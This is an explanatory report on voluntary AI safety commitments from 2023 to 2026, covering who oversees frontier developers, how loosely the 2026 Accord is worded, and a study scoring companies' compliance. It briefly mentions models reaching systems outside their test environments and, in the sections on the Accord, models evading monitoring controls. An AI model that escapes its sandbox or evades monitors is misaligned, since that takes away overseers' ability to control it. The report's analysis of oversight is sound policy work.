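# Voluntary AI safety commitments: what they have achieved, how well they are kept and why they persist

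## The voluntary commitments and who oversees AI companies

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises, not required by law, that AI developers make about how they will test, secure and release their models. Governments have usually brought the companies together to make them. The practice took its present form in July 2023, when seven American companies agreed to eight promises at the White House under President Joe Biden. It continued under Donald Trump, who revoked Biden's main executive order on AI but later gathered the heads of six companies, in September 2026, to sign a new one-page accord. The promises now exist alongside AI laws that California, the European Union and South Korea passed over the same years.

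### Terms

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise about a company's conduct that the law doesn't require and that specifies no legal penalty for breaking it. In July 2023, for example, seven AI companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models by attacking them to find dangerous behaviour (red teaming). A *binding rule* is a requirement that a court or regulator can enforce. Under California's frontier AI law, for example, a large developer that doesn't publish a safety policy risks a civil penalty.

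Breaking a voluntary commitment may still have legal consequences. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine on the 2023 announcement, notes that a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving the public, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deception. The FTC would then be enforcing the general ban on misleading people, and the promise itself would still carry no penalty.

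A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 were frontier models in July 2023 but no longer are. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a *threshold*, the level of capability or risk at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* collects these frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's 2024 policy set one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help a person with basic technical training make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

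A *system card* is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 describes what outside experts found when they probed the model. An *external evaluator*, such as the nonprofit research group METR, is a person or organization outside the company that tests its models or checks its controls.

### The sequence since 2023

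| Date | Commitment | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments, first group | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 12 September 2023 | White House commitments, second group | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 code of conduct | No fixed list; a public reporting scheme opened on 7 February 2025 |
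| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI. Elsewhere: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Zhipu.ai (China). Later additions brought the usual count to 20 |
| 26 July 2024 | White House commitments, last signatory | Apple |
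| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, BharatGen, Cohere, Gnani AI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sarvam AI, Soket, possibly others |
| 4 August 2026 | White House framework for frontier models | Text private; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those at the meeting |
| 29 September 2026 | 2026 Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
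| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to press reports |

Biden's officials presented the first commitments as an interim step toward law. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that they would remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. When Apple joined a year later, the White House said 15 companies had already signed and called the commitments cornerstones of responsible AI innovation.

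The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, has a code that lists 11 actions. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes it as voluntary guidance, which universities and public bodies may endorse as well as companies. Unlike the White House promises, the code has a standing reporting scheme, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an organisation answers set questions on matters such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name but does not review or verify them.

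Participation has grown, but mostly among organisations that are not frontier developers. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Reporting Framework*, counts 19 companies in the first batch of April 2025. The OECD's public list shows 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for 2026 up to late November. The OECD (2026) launched a revised version of the scheme on 2 June that year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years. The list has no entries under the names Meta, xAI or Nvidia, but it includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. The rise from 25 to 35 is therefore weak evidence about how frontier developers handle severe risks.

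The Seoul commitments covered a narrower subject and drew companies from more countries. Britain and South Korea announced them at a summit in May 2024. The 16 organisations listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, include companies from France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework. CIO Dive reported that the frameworks would set thresholds at which a company would shut a model down, and that the companies aimed to publish them by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update of 7 February 2025 that added more organisations.

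The commitments announced at the 2026 summit in India had a different focus. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented them as a way to advance inclusive and responsible AI. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes two voluntary commitments. According to The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory*, one is about measuring how people use AI in the economy and the other is about testing AI systems across languages and cultures. Neither addresses dangerous capabilities, so they did not extend what the companies had promised at Seoul.

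The US government returned to severe risks that summer. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a White House meeting with the main developers had produced a new voluntary framework for frontier models. This article and *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many of the framework's details remained confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether companies keep their commitments.

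The 2026 Accord, which is public, followed a run of security failures at AI companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The six companies that signed it promised internal controls, staff with the power to apply them, outside evaluation and review by an independent board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the Accord.

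Dates came two months later. Each company, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, agreed to do the following by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding, but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one. Without a penalty, the commitments remain voluntary in the sense defined above.

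The Dumfries House Principles are even looser. King Charles III brought AI executives to a Scottish country house in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts policy conferences, then led confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, refers to signatories, but the official announcement, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), refers only to participants from the same companies and from Amazon. It also disclaims any aim to prescribe a regulatory system. It is unclear whether any company has promised anything specific under the principles.

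### Who can inspect, fine or stop a developer

Many authorities and private bodies each oversee part of what a frontier developer does, and none oversees all of it. The table separates the right to examine a model or a company's records from the power to fine and the power to keep a model off the market. For California, the EU, China and South Korea, it lists the powers in the laws as enacted, and amendments during 2026 may have changed details.

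| Overseer | Inspect? | Fine? | Stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Yes | No, though it can dismiss executives | Yes |
| External evaluators | Only as far as the company agrees | No | No |
| US federal bodies | Model tests by agreement; the FTC can demand documents in an investigation | Not for an unsafe model as such; the FTC can pursue deceptive statements | No general power |
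| US states (California as the example) | No routine inspection; developers must report serious incidents | Yes, up to $1 million per violation, through the courts | No |
| European Union | Yes, the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, it can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
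| United Kingdom | Model tests by agreement, through the AI Security Institute | Not under any general AI law | No general power |
| China | Yes, for services offered to the public in China | Yes, mainly under data and cybersecurity laws | Yes, through checks before launch and orders to suspend a service |
| South Korea | Yes, the science ministry can investigate | Up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year from January 2026 | No approval before release; the ministry can order a company to end a violation |

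In the United States, the developer's own board has the fullest view of a model and undisputed power to hold it back. But its directors also have a duty to the company's commercial success, which is presumably why the Accord asks for an independent committee. External evaluators depend on the company more directly, because it decides what they may see and, under an ordinary contract, what they may publish.

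Federal bodies have influence over AI companies but little formal power. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that frontier developers already work by agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models. The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and named after the administration's new official term for AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and is building a channel for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks. Its leaders have told companies that they will not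 tolerate late notification, but their first official meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

That leaves the FTC as the federal agency with the clearest legal route to sanctioning a company for a broken promise. When Trump told reporters which agencies would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noted, not the FTC. The omission doesn't change the law, but it gives companies little reason to expect the FTC to bring such a case soon.

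The EU and China have the strongest formal powers over AI companies. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, but companies don't need a licence from it before releasing one. Chinese authorities can hold up the launch of a service offered to the public, but they have little power over an American model that its developer does not offer in China. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and has one of the largest government testing teams, but it still depends on companies to give that team access.

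Most frontier developers are American, so the gap in US federal law matters most. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them. More than three years later, Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, and the White House has added to the original eight commitments. This raises the questions of whether the companies keep their commitments and why binding rules have not replaced them.

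## What the promises say and what they leave open

Outsiders can tell whether a company has kept a promise only if the promise is specific enough. One of the eight White House promises of 2023 was to publish a report on every significant new model a company released, covering the model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. If a company releases a major model without a report, anyone can see the breach. Another was to give priority to research on the risks that AI poses to society. It is hard to say what would break that promise, since a company with one small team on the subject could argue that it had made the subject a priority.

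A fully checkable promise specifies six things: who must act, what they must do, what event triggers the duty, the deadline, who checks, and what happens if they fail. The first five help people recognise a breach, while the last determines how much a breach harms the company. The table shows how the three main sets of commitments handle each part.

| Part | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | 2026 Accord |
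|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Each company that signed | Each organisation that signed | Each of the six companies that signed |
| What act | Eight promises, including red teaming by insiders and outsiders and a public report on each significant model | Publish a safety framework with thresholds; hold a model back if safeguards cannot keep its risks below them | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
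| What trigger | For promises about particular models, the release of one more powerful than the industry frontier | For the framework, none; for holding a model back, a threshold that the company sets itself | Training and deploying frontier models, with no set level of danger |
| By when | No general date; reports and red teaming go with a release | The framework by the AI summit in France, February 2025 | No date in the September text; dates for first steps added in December |
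| Checked by whom | Nobody, though outside experts take part in red teaming | Nobody in particular; companies explain what part outsiders play, if any | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |
| With what consequence | None | None for the company | None for the company; the board committee is to see that problems get fixed |

All three sets identify the companies clearly, and none has a penalty. They differ most in the middle rows.

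### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

The 2023 promises about particular models apply only to models that are more powerful overall than the industry frontier. The text's examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. It is unclear whether the frontier is fixed at its 2023 level or moves as companies release better models. A company that releases a model far ahead of GPT-4 but slightly behind a rival's newest owes the public a report if the frontier is fixed, but owes nothing if it moves. A moving frontier would exempt most developers at any given time.

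The red-teaming promise is also hard to apply. The companies agreed to draw on independent experts and to pay attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others, but they did not specify how many experts to involve, how long the tests should last or how much access the experts should have. A company could keep the promise by giving two specialists a week with a nearly finished model or by giving fifty specialists several months. Researchers who later scored companies' compliance, measured as the share of yes-or-no indicators each company met, therefore had to decide for themselves what counted as evidence.

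The Seoul commitments added a deadline for companies to publish a safety framework, which was the opening of the French summit in February 2025. This made it easy to check whether a company had published one on time, but the commitments left the quality of the framework to the company.

The more demanding part of the Seoul text requires each company to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduce it. In the extreme case, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Accord contains an equivalent promise. But the company chooses the threshold, decides whether the model has reached it and judges whether its own safeguards are adequate. Outsiders could be sure of a breach only if the company published a precise threshold, published test results showing that a model had crossed it, and then released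 the model without stronger safeguards. Companies that set precise thresholds are therefore more exposed to criticism than those that keep them vague.

Several qualifications weaken the text further. Companies may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighs the public benefit. They may also change their approach as the science develops, if they explain the change publicly. They promised to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so.

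### The Accord's four layers

The Accord is more specific about a company's internal organisation than either earlier text. The American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has published it under the title White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document itself is short. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes two pages, one of them for signatures, which Trump posted on his social network, Truth Social. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers in detail:

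1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team, with the authority to do so, makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
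3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It oversees their work and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The clause on hacking comes closest to a promise about results. Mascellino connects it with earlier disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached systems outside their test environments. If a signatory's model breaks into another organisation's computers, outsiders can reasonably conclude that the company's controls failed. It is harder to say whether the company broke its promise, because it could reply that it had promised robust controls and had them, but that no control works every time.

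The phrase "operating as intended" matters even more, because it defines what the internal team and the outside auditor are supposed to look for. The company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a control is meant to search 1% of an AI agent's actions for signs of hacking, and it reliably does so, it operates as intended and an auditor can truthfully report that. The Accord does not require the auditor to ask whether 1% is enough or whether the model is safe to release, which are the questions customers and the public would most like an auditor to answer.

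The Accord also lets companies choose between an auditor and an evaluator, and requires only one. An auditor typically compares records and procedures with a set of criteria, while an evaluator tests the model itself. An auditor might confirm that staff reviewed every alert from a monitoring system but miss that a model can avoid triggering alerts. If an evaluator found that weakness, they might still not learn that staff had ignored the alerts for a month.

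The board committee brings the findings to people who can delay a release or dismiss an executive. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the signing that boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). The Accord does not define an independent director, though American stock exchanges have their own definitions for the companies they list. It also sets no threshold at which the committee must hold a model back. The committee must see that the company fixes problems, but it could do so while the model remains on sale. A founder who controls most of the votes can also choose the directors who sit on the committee.

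### What "should" commits a company to

According to Mascellino, the Accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" set up these layers. Webindia123, which carried a report by the Indian news agency ANI, used "must" and "mandates", which overstate the obligation. In technical standards, "shall" usually marks a requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation that people may depart from for good reason. So the main clause, on its own, is a view about how responsible developers ought to behave.

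In the closing lines, the signatories turn that view into a promise. They call the controls and audits critical whether or not anyone requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Together, the two passages commit each company to having all four layers at some point. A company would plainly break the Accord by announcing that it would never hire an outside auditor, but it could still argue that it had complied if it waited three years and then had an auditor examine a single control.

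The loose wording would also make a deception case harder for the FTC, because the agency has to show that the company's statement was misleading. That is easier to show for a statement such as "an outside firm tested this model before release" than for a commitment to hire an auditor without specifying when or how independent the auditor must be.

Under the Accord, audit reports go to the company's board committee. Companies do not have to publish any of the findings, and the Accord has no provision for government review. Government access to new models falls under the separate voluntary framework, which the White House has kept private. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which AI policy advocates sent to Trump on 9 September, objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems and asked him to release the framework's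 text.

The signatories nevertheless expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence that the technology operates as intended. Unless a company chooses to publish the findings, customers and the public will have to rely on its word. The Accord is weaker here than the 2023 commitments, which included public reports on models. Those commitments still apply to the companies that made them, but xAI never signed them and has no comparable duty to report under the Accord.

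Trump himself seemed doubtful about outside inspection. Duball quotes him telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He may have meant government inspectors, since the third layer depends on outsiders inspecting the models.

### The December dates

Stan reports that in early December the companies and the White House task force on AI set some of the deadlines missing from the September text. The safety team, the external auditor and the roadmap for technical safety controls are due by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards and the board committee's meeting are due by 31 January 2027.

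The dates make some breaches recognisable for the first time. A company that has no external auditor on 1 January 2027 will have missed a deadline, and cannot argue that it always meant to hire one later. Outsiders may not find out, however, because the roadmap is the only one of the five items that the companies promised to announce. A company need not say whether it has formed a team, signed a contract with an auditor or adopted internal standards. Journalists will probably ask all six companies in January, and a refusal to answer would be informative, though not proof of a breach.

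Two of the January items are loose in other ways. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so six companies could adopt six different minimums and all meet the deadline. The companies also only aim to hold the board committee's meeting, so a company that schedules it for late January and then postpones it has still met its commitment.

The missing deadline for finishing the audit is the largest gap. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, spend the spring negotiating what the auditor may examine, and receive the first findings in 2028. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so by then the company would probably have replaced the models it was using when it signed, and the audit might only describe controls on systems that few people still use.

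### Two audits that both fulfil the Accord

Even an audit done promptly may reveal little. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) points out that the Accord does not specify who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the Accord names no auditors, which leaves the choice to the companies.

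In a hypothetical example, companies A and B each run twenty safety controls, and each hires an outside firm in December.

Company A picks a consultancy that helped design its controls the year before. The contract covers two of the twenty controls: a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, and a log of which employees open the files that contain the model. The consultants read the documentation, interview staff and confirm that both controls work as described. They send the board a favourable report after three weeks.

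Company B picks an evaluator that has no other business with it. The evaluator may test any of the twenty controls, use unreleased models and examine records of their training. Its staff spend three months trying to get a model past the company's monitoring. They succeed several times and report to the board that four controls do not work.

Both companies have engaged an outside auditor or evaluator and obtained an assessment of whether controls operate as intended. A critic might object that A's consultants were checking their own work and so were not independent. That objection would succeed under the professional rules for auditors of financial accounts, but the Accord has no such rules, and A can answer that the consultancy is a separate company with separate owners. The narrow scope of A's assessment is even harder to object to, because the Accord does not specify how many controls an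 auditor must examine.

To outsiders, A may even look like the safer company, because it can truthfully announce that an external review found no problems, while B has a list of four failures. If B's managers expect customers or journalists to learn of the list, they have a reason to order a narrower audit next time, which the undefined clause allows.

Desai proposes a set of shared expectations, including minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins and an independent check on the quality of the assessors' work. She also wants reports to state clearly what the assessors examined and what they left out. That last measure would take little effort and would be enough to separate A from B, because readers would see "two controls of twenty" beside the favourable result. She adds that assessors need enough evidence and the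 freedom to report bad news. Neither is guaranteed when the company under review pays for the assessment and sets the terms of access.

Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors, so her case for accreditation deserves some caution. But anyone can check her main observation, that the definitions are missing, by reading the third layer. She also acknowledges that smaller developers will not be able to take part if assessments become too expensive.

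### The case for loose wording

Supporters of the Accord can reasonably reply that a stricter text might have had fewer signatures. Zuckerberg called the agreement "an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada, which also reports that the leaders at the meeting disagreed about how serious the risks are. He told reporters that it was a start, not the only thing the companies would ever do. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, also regards the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

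Another argument for loose wording is that methods for testing AI models are still developing. A detailed list of tests from 2023 would have suited chatbots better than the agents of 2026, which can operate computers for hours. A company bound to that list might spend its effort on outdated tests and neglect newer dangers. Under the Accord, the companies are to meet regularly to update standards and best practices as models become more capable. If those meetings produce precise standards, the loose text will have been a useful first stage. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and by then lawmakers would have some experience to draw on.

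This argument works well for the content of the tests. Nobody knows the best way to find out whether a model would evade monitoring, so fixing one method for years would be a mistake. The argument also has some force for thresholds, because developers and governments are still learning which capabilities make a serious attack more likely.

Scientific uncertainty does not explain the gaps in the rest of the promise. Whatever the state of the science, a company can disclose its auditor's name, fees and other contracts, give a completion date, state the scope and publish a summary with sensitive details removed. Desai notes that the assurance profession has spent decades developing standards for competence and independence in financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy, so the companies had models to adapt. They also agreed on the December deadlines about nine weeks after signing, without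 needing any advance in testing methods. The desire to get six rivals to sign quickly better explains most of the gaps. That may have been a good enough reason in September, but it becomes weaker each time the companies meet and do not fill gaps they could fill.

The Dumfries House Principles leave even more open than the Accord, which has six signatories and a first deadline of 31 December. They fail the first part of the six-part test because it is uncertain which companies, if any, have agreed to them, so nobody can accuse a particular company of breaking them. The principles may still influence what executives and governments regard as responsible behaviour, as a shared statement of aims sometimes does.

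## How far companies kept the 2023 White House commitments

The most detailed check of the 2023 White House commitments found public evidence for about half of what the companies had promised. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they themselves had published by 31 December 2024. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

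Each compliance score is the share of yes-or-no indicators that a company met. Some companies probably lost points for work they did but never wrote about, and some points rest only on a company's description of itself. An average of 52% therefore does not mean that the companies broke 48% of their promises.

### From eight promises to 480 scores

The researchers split the eight promises into 30 indicators, with two to seven for each promise. Each indicator is a phrase taken from the commitments. For example, the promise to prioritize research on societal risks has four indicators, which cover whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of its products), advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

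The researchers scored each of 16 companies on 30 indicators. A company got 1 on an indicator if they found one of its own documents showing that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. They ignored press reports, leaks and outside analyses, partly so that each company would control its own score. They gathered technical reports, system cards, policies and blog posts by hand, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for documents they had missed. For indicators about a particular model, they judged each company by its flagship model at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

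Two of the four authors independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four authors discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which slightly overstates it, because they awarded about half of all possible points and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

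Wang and colleagues also wrote their detailed criteria during the scoring, as disagreements came up, so a rule could have drifted to fit companies already scored. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes in safety frameworks, guarded against this by giving its second coders a fixed set of rules. But Wang and colleagues published all 480 scores with their reasons, so anyone who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

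### Scores by promise

The averages for the two groups of signatories in this table are calculated from the study's scores for each company. The column for all 16 companies also includes Apple, which joined in July 2024.

| Promise | Indicators | All 16 | July 2023 group (7) | September 2023 group (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 3 | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 50% | 75% | 31% |
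| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 38% | 0% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 71% | 41% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall | 30 | 52% | 69% | 42.5% |

Companies scored highest on watermarking and provenance tools, which mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can tell where they came from, but this score is also the most misleading. Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI got all four points because their flagship models do not generate sound or images. Leaving out those 28 scoring decisions lowers the overall average from 52% to 49%. The companies whose models do generate sound or images still did well, with an average above 80%.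 Apple was the exception, scoring zero because it said it intended to label AI-generated images but offered no evidence that it had started.

Some other points were easy to earn. Every company reported what its models can do, which is good practice but also helps with marketing. Every company also got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing office at the time. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the harder point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreements giving the institute access to their models.

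Companies scored low on red teaming because the researchers wanted evidence of testing for specific dangers. The commitments list biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their testing covered all of these. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

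OpenAI met 25 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. IBM met 16, Nvidia 15, Salesforce 14 and Cohere 13. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each met 11, and Apple met 4. The paper's text gives Anthropic and Microsoft the same 83% score as OpenAI, but its table does not, and only the table's figures produce the reported average. That average also varies between 52% and 54% across versions of the paper. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

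### Why model weights scored lowest

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Someone who steals them can run the model without having paid to train it, and can remove its safeguards. The companies promised to protect unreleased weights, and the study looked for cybersecurity measures specific to weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

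Eleven of the 16 companies met none of the three indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, while Amazon and Google met one. Anthropic was the only company to describe a programme against insider threats. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and systems that control access. Meta stated an intention to detect insider threats but gave no evidence of having done so. Its case is unusual because it lets anyone download the weights of its Llama models, so the promise to protect weights matters to it mainly before release.

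Companies have good reasons to say little about how they protect their model weights. A detailed account would help a thief, and the commitments required companies to protect the weights, not to describe the protection. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each indicator, so others could presumably publish as much without harm. This is a fair criticism of the companies' openness but much weaker evidence about their security, because a company with excellent protection and a company with none would both score zero if neither published anything. Cohere, for instance, stated that it limited access to cloud infrastructure to employees who needed it. The researchers gave no point because the statement did not mention weights, but if Cohere stores its weights in that infrastructure, the limit may well protect them.

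The average score for weight security depends on how the scorers treat Palantir. In the headline result, Palantir is one of 11 companies at zero, and the average is 17%. The detailed scores in a later version give Palantir all three points by default, because the scorers did not believe that it develops frontier models. Those points raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero.

### One company's score in detail

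OpenAI scored 83% by meeting 25 of 30 indicators. It met all three for red teaming, all four for information sharing, both for outside reporting of flaws and all four for watermarking. It met two of three for model weights, five of seven for public reports, three of four for societal risks and two of three for society's challenges.

OpenAI's two points for outside reporting of flaws are open to doubt. The researchers awarded them because OpenAI had announced a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, and they read it as covering problems with models. But in Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, said the scheme excluded issues with OpenAI's models. If he is right, OpenAI should certainly lose the point for including AI systems in its scheme,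 and arguably the other too, since the promise was about finding weaknesses in AI. Losing both would leave OpenAI with 23 points, or 77%, and move it from first place to a tie with Google, behind Anthropic.

Other doubtful scoring decisions went against OpenAI. The report on o1 discusses many safety problems, but the researchers gave no point for reporting limitations because the account was not comprehensive. OpenAI and Microsoft also set up a $2 million fund for public education about AI. The researchers gave no credit for it because they judged that it dealt with what AI can do, not with its nature, limitations or impact. Changing those two scores instead would give OpenAI 27 points, or 90%. A difference of a few points between two companies therefore means little, though no reasonable set of changes would bring Apple close to OpenAI.

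The main score counts every indicator equally, so promises with more indicators count for more. Public reports on models account for 23% of the total and outside reporting of flaws for only 7%. The paper's table of scores also includes an average that weights all eight promises equally. OpenAI scores 85% on that measure, Apple 11% and the average company 48%, so the overall picture hardly changes. But losing the two disputed bug bounty indicators would lower OpenAI's score by 12.5 percentage points instead of 6.7, because they make up a whole promise.

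Neither method gives more weight to promises that prevent more harm. Listing a model's appropriate uses counts as much as running a programme against insider threats. Readers who care mainly about severe risks will learn more from the scores for red teaming and model weight security than from the total.

### Early and later signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 42.5% for the eight that signed that September. The July group had about 17 months before the cut-off and the September group had more than 15, so the extra time is unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the July group's businesses better.

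Their other comparison supports this. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that develop the most capable models, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 39%. But those six are the July group without Inflection, so the two comparisons are nearly the same. Inflection, which signed in July but was not a forum member, scored 37%, about the same as the weaker September signatories. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that being a large frontier developer mattered more than signing early.

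Membership also raised the scores directly. The researchers gave each of the six members two points because they were members, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. These could account for up to 7 percentage points of the 35-point gap between members and the other companies.

The watermarking points, by contrast, narrow the gap between the July and September signers, because six of the seven companies that got them by default signed in September. Without those points, the September average drops to 36%, the July average barely changes, and the gap grows from about 27 percentage points to 32. The July signers therefore did publish more evidence of keeping the commitments, but this doesn't show that signing earlier makes a company behave better.

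### Which way the errors run

The study counts a lack of public evidence as failure, which lowers the scores. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reports, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company that shared warnings with the government in confidence could have kept its promise and still scored zero. The effect is strongest for model weights and information sharing. It hardly applies to public reports, because a company that publishes nothing has broken that promise, so the 64% average for public reports comes closest to a direct measure of compliance.

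Some of the researchers' criteria lower the scores further because they require more than the companies promised. The commitments mention "helping citizens understand" AI, but to earn the point, a company needed a sustained initiative covering the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. No company qualified. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero in that category because it did not show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. A graded scale would have given it some credit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses such a scale, from 0% to 100%, to score a different set of promises.

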